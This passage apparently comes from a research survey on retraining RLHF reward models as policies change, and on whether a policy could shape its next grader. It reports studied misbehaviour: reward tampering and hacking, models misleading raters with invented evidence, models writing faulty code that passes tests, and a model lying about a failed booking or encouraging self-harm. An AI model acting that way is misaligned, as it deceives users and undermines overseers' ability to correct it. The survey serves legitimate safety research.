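The loop can still go wrong when the raters make no mistakes and the policy has no incentive to interfere. Suppose a reward model overrates padded answers, and 30% of the policy's outputs are padded at the first refresh. The developers collect 1,000 comparisons between two outputs of the current policy. In about 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, one answer is padded and the other is not. The raters prefer the unpadded answers, the new reward model learns this, and further training almost eliminates the padding. Later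 rounds then contain few comparisons that involve it:

| Refresh | Padded outputs | Useful comparisons, newest round only | Useful comparisons, 1,000 drawn evenly from all rounds | Useful comparisons, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 1% | 20 | 220 | 440 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 147 | 442 |

If the developers train each reward model from the same starting point and only on the newest comparisons, the third reward model has just two examples showing that padding is bad. It may overrate padding again, and the policy may return to it. Padded outputs would then be common at the fourth refresh, and the raters could correct the error a second time. By then, the developers might have released the policy that pads its outputs.

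The opposite extreme, in which the policy pads every output, is harder to escape because no comparison sets a padded answer against an unpadded one. A bonus that both answers receive cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward model can keep overrating padding however many times it is retrained. Real padding varies in degree, so comparisons between more and less padded answers would still help. But they could not correct the reward for a fixed habit, such as starting every answer with the same flattering sentence, because both answers would always share it.

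As the policy settles on fewer kinds of output, the two answers in a pair become more alike and the raters' choices become less informative. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. One pair of sampled answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and another was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second pair lets a rater show which answer is right. Their best method sampled 16 answers to each prompt and sent the rater the pair on which 100 small reward predictors disagreed most. This makes better use of the remaining variety, but it cannot select outputs that the policy no longer produces.

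### A length exploit under frozen and refreshed rewards

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026), Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal compared the two kinds of reward in a setting simple enough to see what went wrong. Their reward model is a small classifier that estimates whether a response came from the policy or from a set of expert demonstrations. The more a response looks like an expert's, the higher its reward. The classifier uses only eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measures of topic, and length.

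GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 expert demonstrations, which were for adult and child readers. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The researchers first trained it to imitate the demonstrations, then trained it further with either a frozen classifier or one they kept refitting to recent responses.

The initial classifier treated length as a sign of an expert response. With the classifier frozen, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Under the published weights for adult readers, that growth alone multiplies the odds of "expert" by about ten, ignoring interactions with other features. The classifier eventually rated the policy's responses as more expert-like than the experts' own about 92% of the time.

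An automatic judge compared each trained policy with the original Qwen model:

| | Frozen reward | Refreshed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length with all eight features | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
| Win rate with all eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate without the length feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The policy already won 79.0% of comparisons before this training, so training on the frozen reward made it much worse. Refreshing the reward prevented the exploit without anyone identifying it first. Once the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refreshed one, so the large benefit of refreshing came from fixing a single flaw. Refreshing is more valuable for an ordinary reward model, which has no short list of features that developers could check for a faulty one to delete.

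The reported uncertainty does not cover differences between training runs, and the judge may be biased toward certain styles and lengths. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the refresh data mattered. Each refit gave half the weight to the initial data and half to recent policy responses paired with matching demonstrations, and Wiliński and colleagues did not try leaving out the initial data. The labels in this experiment record where a response came from, so the policy's responses could not be labelled as expert ones, however high they scored.

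### Keeping comparisons from earlier rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested what developers should do with old comparisons. They ran four rounds and collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, which is very small by current standards. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and also scored the finished policies, so the team could see when the small reward models' scores diverged from the "true" ones.

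After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy passed a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance, whether the team trained the reward model on the newest comparisons, an equal-sized sample from all rounds or all the comparisons collected so far. Using all the comparisons worked best. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every method.

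This is weaker evidence for keeping old data than it appears, because by the fourth round the reward model trained on everything had four times as many comparisons as the others, and larger training sets are known to reduce overoptimisation. The equal-sized sample is a fairer test, and it did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. The team measured average quality and did not track whether particular exploits returned. Still, old comparisons don't have to be collected again, so the main drawback of keeping them is longer training.

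Developers can also keep the old reward models and combine their scores. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did no better than using only the newest reward model. With the 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score came close by the fourth round to the results of keeping all the comparisons.

It was also most reliable to restart the policy from its original version after each reward model refresh. When the team instead continued training the latest policy, its outputs became less varied, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Training against a better reward model could not repair a policy that had already overoptimised against a poor one.

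Wolf and colleagues relate the cycle to strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects adapt to them. In those terms, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's outputs produces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. This is generally not true in reinforcement learning, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the retraining will converge.

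### Mixing old and new data in Mutual-Taught

A second experiment separated the kinds of data more clearly but used no raters. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) alternated between updating an 8-billion-parameter policy and its reward model. After each policy update, they paired an output of the new policy with one from the previous policy and labelled the new one as better. They discarded pairs in which the existing reward model scored the older policy's output much higher.

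They combined these pairs with older data, consisting of first-round outputs with labels from the original reward model. Compared with this mixture:

- Using only the older data lowered the policy's score by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 points on Arena-Hard, two tests of how well a model follows instructions. The reward model did not get significantly worse.
- Using only the new pairs made the reward model slightly worse and affected the policy less.

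Shi and colleagues suggest that the older data keep the reward model from forgetting its earlier training, while the new pairs train it to score higher-quality outputs. The results fit this explanation, but they did not measure forgetting separately.

A refresh can improve a reward model in some areas and weaken it in others. After one refresh with the mixture, the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 86.4% to 95.8% for reasoning but fell from 87.8% to 85.1% for safety, and both chat categories declined slightly. An operator who looked only at the average, which rose from 84.7% to 85.8%, would have missed these declines. Safety returned to 87.8% after the second refresh. Shi and colleagues attribute the temporary losses to the policy, which was initially weaker in those areas and so produced poorer training pairs.

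The older data in this experiment were not independent, since the original reward model had labelled them. The new labels were even riskier, because if a policy update exploits an error in the reward model, the method labels the exploit as an improvement. The filter would probably not catch it, since the existing reward model by definition scores an exploit highly.

### Retraining on old ratings alone

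Ackermann and colleagues went further and retrained the reward model without any new outputs or ratings. They kept the original comparisons but gave more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For a pair of outputs A and B, the basic weight is

[π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)]

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the original outputs. In theory, with enough data, this gives the reward model that is best for the current policy.

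The team tested the method on summarising posts, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the raters. The policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time without retraining and 73.6% of the time with two reweighted retrainings.

Much of the improvement may have come from a different change, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which let the policy change more freely. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. A comparison that the current policy is a million times as likely to produce then gets at most 1.4% more weight. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well strong reweighting works.

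Reweighting also cannot supply the missing ratings for kinds of answers that the original policy almost never wrote, because the old comparisons contain little information about them.

As a baseline, Ackermann and colleagues tried an existing method that retrains the reward model on new policy outputs with synthetic labels. Its win rate on the same summarising task was only 57.1%, lower than with no retraining, though results varied widely between runs. It also did worse than no retraining in two of the three other settings they tried. New outputs alone are therefore not enough, although the self-labelled data in Mutual-Taught and *The Flip Side of RLHF* did help.

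### Collapse when the reward model updates continuously

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated both the policy and the reward model after every batch of 64 choices. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a much larger reward model simulated the raters. With earlier algorithms of this type, the policy's performance improved for a while and then collapsed.

Forgetting would be an obvious suspect, because each update to the reward model uses only the newest batch. But the researchers prevented the collapse by changing how they trained the policy, without bringing back any old data. For each output in a pair, the original training signal is

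p − 1/2

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer that output to the other. If p is 0.8 for one output, the signals are +0.3 and −0.3. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both, which they call an affirmative nudge. With a constant of 0.05, for illustration, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25.

This plausibly works because lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others, including strange ones that the reward model has never seen, and the nudge slightly favours outputs that the policy already produces. Reducing the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

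The repaired method did much better than training once on a fixed set of comparisons. With the selection of informative pairs described above, it needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the fixed approach achieved with 200,000. This suggests that a refresh does not always need old comparisons. The reward model in this method continues from its previous state, so it can retain what it learned earlier without retraining on the old data. Wolf and colleagues started each reward model afresh, so it could learn those earlier lessons only from the stored comparisons. The Google DeepMind team reported average win rates and did not test whether the reward model still recognised exploits that the policy had abandoned.

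### Data from outside the loop

Stored comparisons preserve corrections that raters have already made. But their outputs all come from earlier versions of the same policy, so they reveal little about a habit that every version shares. Independent data can provide that information. In the example where every output is padded, none of 1,000 comparisons between the policy's own outputs isolates the padding. If the developers replace 100 of them with comparisons between a policy output and an unpadded answer written by a person, those 100 can isolate the padding.

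Two of the refreshed rewards already drew on an independent source. Wiliński and colleagues used expert demonstrations in every refit. Wang and colleagues refreshed their scoring model on examples for which people had already written critiques, which the policy could not change. Another language model measured how closely each of the policy's critiques matched the human one. Both rewards stayed useful as the policy changed, but neither team tested a refresh without the independent source, so its contribution is unknown.

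Independent data can also introduce errors. If human answers always win, the reward model may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of judging how good it is. The length exploit arose similarly, because length happened to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's first responses. Developers can reduce this risk by having raters judge the mixed pairs without knowing who wrote each answer, so that the policy's answer sometimes wins.

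None of these experiments included an adversarial policy, and none collected new human ratings during training. The policies changed the data only as a side effect of raising their current scores. An adversarial test would need a policy whose training also depended on how its outputs changed the next reward model. Such a policy might avoid producing outputs that would expose an error in the reward model, and the stored comparisons would then include none that correct it.

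## Whether a policy gains by shaping its next reward model

A spammer who reports spam as "not spam" puts in some effort today to get more spam past next month's filter. A policy could do something similar by writing outputs that score slightly worse now but lead to higher scores after the reward model is next retrained. Ordinary training gives a policy no reason to do this, but scores in later rounds could become part of what the policy is optimized for in several ways, some of them unintended.

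### A two-round example

Suppose a policy can write an honest output A, which earns 1 in each of two rounds. It can also write an output B, which earns only 0.8 in the first round but distorts the refresh data, so that the new reward model pays 2 for anything the policy writes in the second round. If the second round has a weight of w relative to the first, the totals are

A: 1 + w

B: 0.8 + 2w

B is worth more only if w is greater than 0.2. In general, the threshold is the immediate loss divided by the later gain. An output that distorts the next reward model with no immediate loss would be worth more for any positive w.

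Training that credits each output only with its own reward sets w to zero. Suppose the policy writes B with probability p, and a single adjustable number controls p. A basic reinforcement learning method then changes that number, on average, in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (w − 0.2)

Training makes B more likely when the result is positive. With w = 0 and p = 0.5, the result is −0.05, so training makes B less likely, no matter how much reward the second round would have given.

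B could still become common by accident. Suppose the distorted reward model gives a reward of 2 only to outputs like B. If the policy still writes B occasionally in the second round, training will reinforce it. The policy then exploits an error that its own earlier outputs caused, although training never rewarded it for causing the error. A spammer, by contrast, poisons the retraining data in order to exploit the resulting error later.

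The example also treats the first round as a single choice, whereas a refresh may use thousands of outputs. If it takes 2,000 outputs like B to raise each later reward by 1, one such output raises it by only 0.0005 and still gives up 0.2 in immediate reward. Writing one more B has a net benefit only if training credits it with the increase on more than 400 later outputs.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable reward learning

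*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. These agents plan over the whole learning process, so they give full weight to an action's later consequences.

They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function R, given the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering a fact about its environment. In that case, some fixed set of probabilities P(R | environment) satisfies

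P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function is correct there.

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it learns, averaged over all possible outcomes. Otherwise it is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker", and becoming a doctor earns 1 if the parent says "doctor".

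| What the parents would answer | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| Both the same, but the child does not know which | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", as the child knows | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle case, both parents are equally likely to give the profitable answer, but when they disagree, the choice of parent still decides the outcome.

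An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to earn the reward if the other side wins instead. There is still a 50% chance that the reward depends on white winning, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

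Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, they prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Their main result about riggable processes is that a process is riggable if and only if, after some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy takes actions that are worse by every reward function the agent might learn. For example, suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Producing output B likewise lowers the policy's reward now but leads to a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

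The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each agent could visit a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". Until an agent asked, its reward was an average of the two careers' rewards, so the agent never asked and went directly to the money. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward function. A policy that avoided outputs likely to expose an error in its reward model would be behaving similarly.

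A refreshed reward model is riggable under this definition, because the policy's outputs determine which comparisons the raters make. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that any learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A policy that planned far enough ahead could therefore gain by steering the process, but training on immediate rewards will not necessarily produce such a policy.

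### Feedback tampering and its remedies

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained or updated. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent visits the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its total observed reward sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

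The proposed remedies change which reward function the agent uses to evaluate the future:

| What the agent maximises | Behaviour in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The current reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| The current reward function, as if it would never change | Does not avoid the user or touch the tiles, and collects diamonds once corrected | Cannot prepare for corrections |
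| The user's intended reward, with feedback as evidence of it | Visits the user as soon as possible | Depends on the designer's assumptions about how feedback reflects intentions |
| The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction that would not have occurred under the safe policy |

Either version of the first approach, maximising the current reward function, removes the advantage of B in the two-round example. The agent evaluates the second round with the current reward model, so it gains nothing from the inflated reward of 2. But an agent that takes later changes to its reward function into account has a new reason to interfere, because a corrected reward function would make it abandon its present goal.

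Ordinary reward-model refreshes already resemble the version that ignores changes, since training does not use the rewards a later reward model would give. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for this version also requires the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's behaviour, and they note that such assumptions may not fully hold in practice.

Under the last remedy in the table, developers would retrain the reward model only on outputs from a fixed policy, which the current policy cannot influence. But the reward model would then become unreliable as the current policy moved away from the fixed one, which is the problem that refreshes are meant to solve. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea behind this remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told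 to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

### Episodes that span a refresh

In reinforcement learning, an episode is a sequence of actions whose rewards are added together during training. For a chatbot, an episode usually ends with the reply. If developers update the reward model only between rounds, as in the standard cycle, the reward model doesn't change during an episode, and w stays at zero.

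Longer tasks and more frequent updates could change this. If developers updated the reward model as often as Asghari and colleagues did, an agent working for hours might have its early work rated and used to update the model that later gives its final score.

How much that score counts depends on the discount, which reduces the weight of later rewards. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the weight falls below 0.2 after about 160 steps. At 0.1%, this takes about 1,600 steps. With no discount, the second round's score counts fully.

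Even then, the policy would have little data from which to learn that writing B increases its later reward. All outputs from one round contribute to the same new reward model, so each refresh provides only one observation of their combined effect. Meanwhile, the policy receives a lower immediate reward every time it writes B. Developers can also remove the incentive by scoring each whole episode with the reward model in use when it began.

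### Selection among training runs

Later rewards can also count when developers choose between trained policies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that improve their results by changing their own future data. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to pursue it, even though doing so would improve its performance. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

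In their first test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best prediction for the current step was 0 for both. But predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other exactly 0 at the next step. The learner could therefore accept a larger error now to make the next prediction easier.

The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

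| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1, so it increases the weighted total only if the next reward has a weight above 0.5. The researchers set that weight to zero. As expected, agents trained with a basic method almost always learned to defect.

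They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, randomly varying settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still trained only on its immediate reward. The learners in the first test also often began to sacrifice accuracy now for easier predictions later.

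One reason is that selection can operate over a longer period than training does. Another is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward when selection happens. This second mechanism does not require a population. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, giving future rewards zero weight. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

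For example, if an agent repeats its previous action 90% of the time, its average reward is −0.1 when it cooperates and −0.4 when it defects. Cooperation looks better, although defecting would have earned 0.5 more at every step. This is an exception to the rule that training on immediate rewards doesn't push an agent towards actions like B.

Training a policy could produce the same mistake if it compared scores from different reward models. If outputs like B were most common in rounds with high scores, they would get credit for those scores. Comparing each output only with others scored by the same reward model avoids this, because a bonus they all receive cancels out.

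Selecting among policies can also favour B. Suppose developers train several policies, refresh a separate reward model for each, and keep the policy with the highest final score from its own reward model. A policy that wrote B in the first round now scores 2, and one that wrote A scores 1. The comparison ignores the reward that the first policy gave up earlier by writing B. But selection can only favour B if some of the policies already write it, and a few similar runs may not vary enough for that. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and more frequent selection both made the problem worse.

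Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests, almost to the level seen without selection, though agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Developers could apply the same idea by having independent raters compare all the finished policies, so that no policy benefits from its own reward model.

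Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and could drive other users away. Recommenders chosen by population-based training became accurate sooner but also changed users more, even when compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, above 60%. Context swapping did not prevent this. The researchers had built the effects on users into the simulation, so it shows that selection can strengthen them but not how large they are on real services.

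### Learners that anticipate another learner's update

Developers could also directly give a policy the incentive to shape its next reward model. In opponent shaping, a learner takes account of how its behaviour will change another agent. *LOQA* (2024) describes this as steering the other agent throughout its learning process. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea, with a method called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

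Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine the behaviour of two learners. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the other learner's next update. This update depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can calculate how a change in its own behaviour would alter the update and adjust its behaviour accordingly. If the second learner is a reward model, this calculation supplies exactly the push towards B that ordinary training lacks.

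The method has worked in simple games. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, in which each is likely to copy the other's choice to cooperate or defect. It adds that a LOLA agent without access to its opponent's parameters can use a model of the opponent instead.

LOLA assumes that the other learner improves its own results without trying to shape anyone in return. This assumption fails when two LOLA agents learn together, which *COLA* (2022) identifies as a possible cause of what earlier researchers called "arrogant" behaviour. An ordinary reward model fits the assumption better because it is trained only to match the raters' choices. But those choices also limit the policy, which could steer the update only by influencing which outputs raters see or by misleading the raters. Ordinary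 policy training does not include LOLA's extra calculation, so developers would have to add it deliberately.

### Policies that reason about their grader

A language model might also work out that its outputs affect a later reward model, even if training never taught it to care. The closest evidence is about reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what that grader rewards.

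The definition is hard to test because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing a task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

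The team tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The share of attempts in which the model broke its promise was:

| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone. In 14 coding tests, preference for the grader's style over other authorities' styles also tended to rise during training. Preferences changed comparatively little when neither authority was a grader.

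Training a model to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

It is unclear how general these results are. vigji (2026) tried to replicate them in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, but did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on how varied the training is. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, training on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit of working out what earns reward is useful in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

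A policy that seeks only the highest score from its present grader writes A, which earns 1, rather than B, which earns 0.8. Højmark and colleagues tested whose stated preferences a model followed, not whether it would give up reward now to change what a later grader would reward. Apollo Research's framework concerns how training changes a model, but steering also requires the model to change its own future training signal.

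A policy might seek reward for its own sake or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. The distinction matters because a policy with a longer-term goal would have more reason to care about later rounds. Such a policy would also have an advantage over a group of spammers, since its outputs all come from the same model and could follow the same plan without communication.

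Training would still work against such a plan. Each time the policy reasoned that it should write B, it would earn 0.2 less than for A, and training would weaken that reasoning. The plan would be most likely to survive if B earned almost as much reward as A, or if the policy wrote B so rarely that training had little chance to correct it.

### The nearest demonstrated cases

None of these experiments shows a policy deliberately steering the retraining of its own reward model. Two other experiments come closer. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes, including opportunities to tamper with the reward or evaluate their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This shows that training can teach a model to influence its reward when this raises the reward immediately,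 but it does not show a policy accepting a lower reward now to get a higher one after its reward model is retrained.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 during training and used each rating as the answer's reward. Because the same model wrote and rated the answers, every update to the policy also changed the grader. The 60 runs ended very differently. In one, the model praised its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft".

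Zhong calls this a toy project. The training rewarded the rating step only for giving a valid number, so the model got no direct reward for grading more leniently. Any change in its standards could have been a side effect of learning to write different answers.

A direct test could borrow context swapping from Krueger and colleagues. In one condition, each policy's outputs would retrain its own reward model. In the other, pairs of policies would exchange outputs, so that each retrained the other's reward model. If policies wrote outputs like B more often when retraining their own reward model, a likely explanation would be that they benefit later. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, since swapping also failed to change the behaviour of the simulated news recommenders.

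## Wrong ratings that reach the refreshed reward model

A spammer who games votes has to open accounts and click "not spam" from them. A policy can get higher reward from wrong labels without casting any votes, if its outputs lead honest raters to choose the worse answer. The next refresh then trains the reward model to prefer that answer, and further training of the policy makes such outputs more common. Wrong ratings can also come from users who reward whatever pleases them, or from attackers who deliberately rate dishonestly. The data can look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

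### When most raters prefer the worse answer

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the worse of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model then fits their choices best when the scores differ by

R(worse) − R(better) = ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.4 the difference is −0.41, so the better answer still scores higher. At p = 0.6 it is +0.41, and training rewards the worse answer. More ratings make the estimate more precise, which helps only if p is below one half. The chance that the worse answer wins a majority is:

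| Number of ratings | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Random mistakes do much less harm. If 30% of raters click at random and the rest choose correctly, p is 0.15 and the better answer leads by 1.73. Even if 90% click at random, the better answer still leads by 0.20. Only a bias that many raters share can reverse the order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that a reward model can learn such a bias and that policy training can then amplify it.

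The amplification can be large. If the policy chooses between only these two answers and training finds the best balance between the score and a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of the worse answer are multiplied by

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.6, that factor is about 58. A policy that used to give the worse answer 10% of the time would now give it about 86% of the time. With p = 0.4, it would give the worse answer 0.2% of the time.

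Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They show that training does not always favour the kind of answer with the higher average score. Suppose half of a policy's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user and score 0, except for one in 100 that scores 2. Corrections have the higher average, and under a strong penalty (β = 1) they become more common. Under a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the rare answers that score 2 dominate, and the policy becomes about 220 times as likely to agree as to correct. They also show that the effect nearly disappears if the starting policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there are then few alternatives for training to reinforce.

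### Raters misled by persuasive answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could push real raters' error rate above one half. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs. Independent answer keys and test suites showed which outputs were correct.

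For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly run a few simple tests.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and the students had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

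| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote afterward. The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

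The readers were choosing between two answers, so their error rates can go directly into the formula. With the general reward, the wrong answer's score difference would rise from −0.13 to +0.86, and a model refreshed on those judgements would reward the wrong answer. For the programs, the error rate stayed just below one half. Wen and colleagues did not refresh a reward model, so their experiment only shows what kind of ratings one might have collected.

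### A dispute about what caused the result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that the training had made correct answers very hard to learn. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

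The team then repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and raising the score no longer reduced correctness.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests does not fit this explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered. They did not rerun the other two settings or the study with human raters. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

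Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The team said many developers shorten texts this way, and that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long articles.

The measurements of the raters still stand. People with the passage in front of them accepted most of the wrong answers. But there is now little evidence that a well-built training process would produce such a policy. The result is better read as a warning about tasks where neither the reward model nor the rater can check the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in a product trained on user feedback.

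### Users who reward what pleases them

A user's thumbs-up is the closest match to a "not spam" report. Both are free and plentiful, and anyone with an account can submit them. But people know whether they wanted an email, while a user can honestly like an answer that is false or harmful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the consequences with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and repeatedly updated it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. This resembles a reward-model refresh, except that the ratings changed the policy directly. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings:

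- In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users to act on violent or self-destructive wishes.
- When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.
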